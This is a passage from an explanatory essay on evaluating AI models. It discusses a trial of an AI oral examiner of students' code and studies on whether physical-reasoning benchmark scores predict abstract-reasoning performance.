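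A larger trial, with students instead of models, faced the same issue. For *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) had an AI examiner question 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University about programs they had submitted. Each student got three questions about specific lines of their code. The next question was harder after a good answer and easier after a poor one, and the final score took the difficulty into account. The examiner could also ask what the program would do with different input, which is the same idea as replacing the water with ping-pong balls.

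Students were allowed to use AI to write their programs, so the researchers wanted to know whether students who submitted good code understood it. On the last exercise, there was almost no correlation (−0.07) between the quality of a student's code and their examination score. The examination score correlated at 0.42 with the student's average grade across the degree. The difference suggests that a student's explanation can reveal something that the finished work doesn't, just as follow-up questions can reveal more than a correct first answer. But average grades are a rough measure of understanding, and Sarne and colleagues didn't compare the AI's grades with those of human examiners.

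The trial also shows that an automated examiner can repeat one mistake many times. A file supplied by the course staff contained a fault, and the model reviewing the code took points off for it in 148 of 216 reviews. Students filed 23 appeals, only 13 of them because of this error, so most of the affected students didn't complain. Staff upheld 16 of the 23 at least in part, including all five that disputed the examination itself. Anyone using a model as an examiner should check a random sample of its marks by hand, since complaints reveal only some errors.

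The student trials also can't show that the same method works on models, since a model may explain the fish tank perfectly and then make a mistake no student would.

### Do physical answers predict abstract ones?

A physical interview would be much more useful if it also showed whether to trust the same model on law or philosophy. Models that do well on physical tests tend to do well on abstract ones too. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) combined the scores of 51 models on 12 tests of physical and spatial skills into one overall physical score. The models' ranking on this score had a correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on MMLU-Pro (a text-only test of knowledge and reasoning), 0.73 with their ranking on GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), and 0.95 with their ranking on an overall score for nine general tests.

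These figures don't show that physical skill in particular predicts abstract skill. The models with published sizes ranged from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, and all the models were released over about two years, so the larger and newer ones would probably do better on almost any test. When Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the effect of general ability, the average correlation among the physical tests fell from 0.49 to 0.25, so about half of what those tests had in common was not specifically physical. All 12 tests also used images or video, so they are poor evidence about typed questions.

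In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) used typed questions to test whether common sense scores predict performance on other tasks. They gave 23 open models four well-known common sense tests, including one about the use of physical objects, and eight further tasks about social, linguistic and physical situations. Common sense scores correlated mainly with scores on two of these tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. No correlation remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for model size, model family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense. With only 23 models, though, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

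Across all the comparisons, tests also correlated less strongly with tasks about the same kind of subject than with tasks about different kinds. If physical tests don't reliably predict physical tasks better than other tasks, there is little reason to expect them to be especially informative about ethics.

Other comparisons also find that scores tend to rise together. Across 15 tests, the research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. (Epoch's separate page on the method reverses the two figures.) Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives SimpleBench, which includes many everyday physical questions, a weight of 0.27 in an overall measure of ability, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

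Even skill at one abstract subject doesn't always predict skill at another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations between all its main tests, but the correlation between one coding test and MMLU-Pro, both abstract, is only 0.04.

Most of these results could arise because physical and abstract scores both depend on general ability. Suppose that each correlates at 0.8 with general ability and that they have nothing else in common. They would then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is close to Epoch's figure for different kinds of test. Physical questions would help to predict abstract performance, but so would almost any other good test.

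All these correlations also compare models with one another, so they can help someone choose between two models but don't show whether a particular model's argument about free will is sound. The abstract tests mostly have answer keys, so the results provide little evidence about essays and open discussion. To test those, the questioner can apply the same method to the subject itself. If a model argues that a fair division must be an equal one, the questioner can ask for a counterexample, change one fact in it and see whether the model's verdict changes.

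To test directly whether interview results predict essay quality, researchers could interview many models about physical scenes and have experts mark the same models' essays without knowing which model wrote them. They would need about 47 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between interview marks and essay marks. They would also have to measure general ability separately, to find out whether the interviews help predict essay marks once general ability is known.
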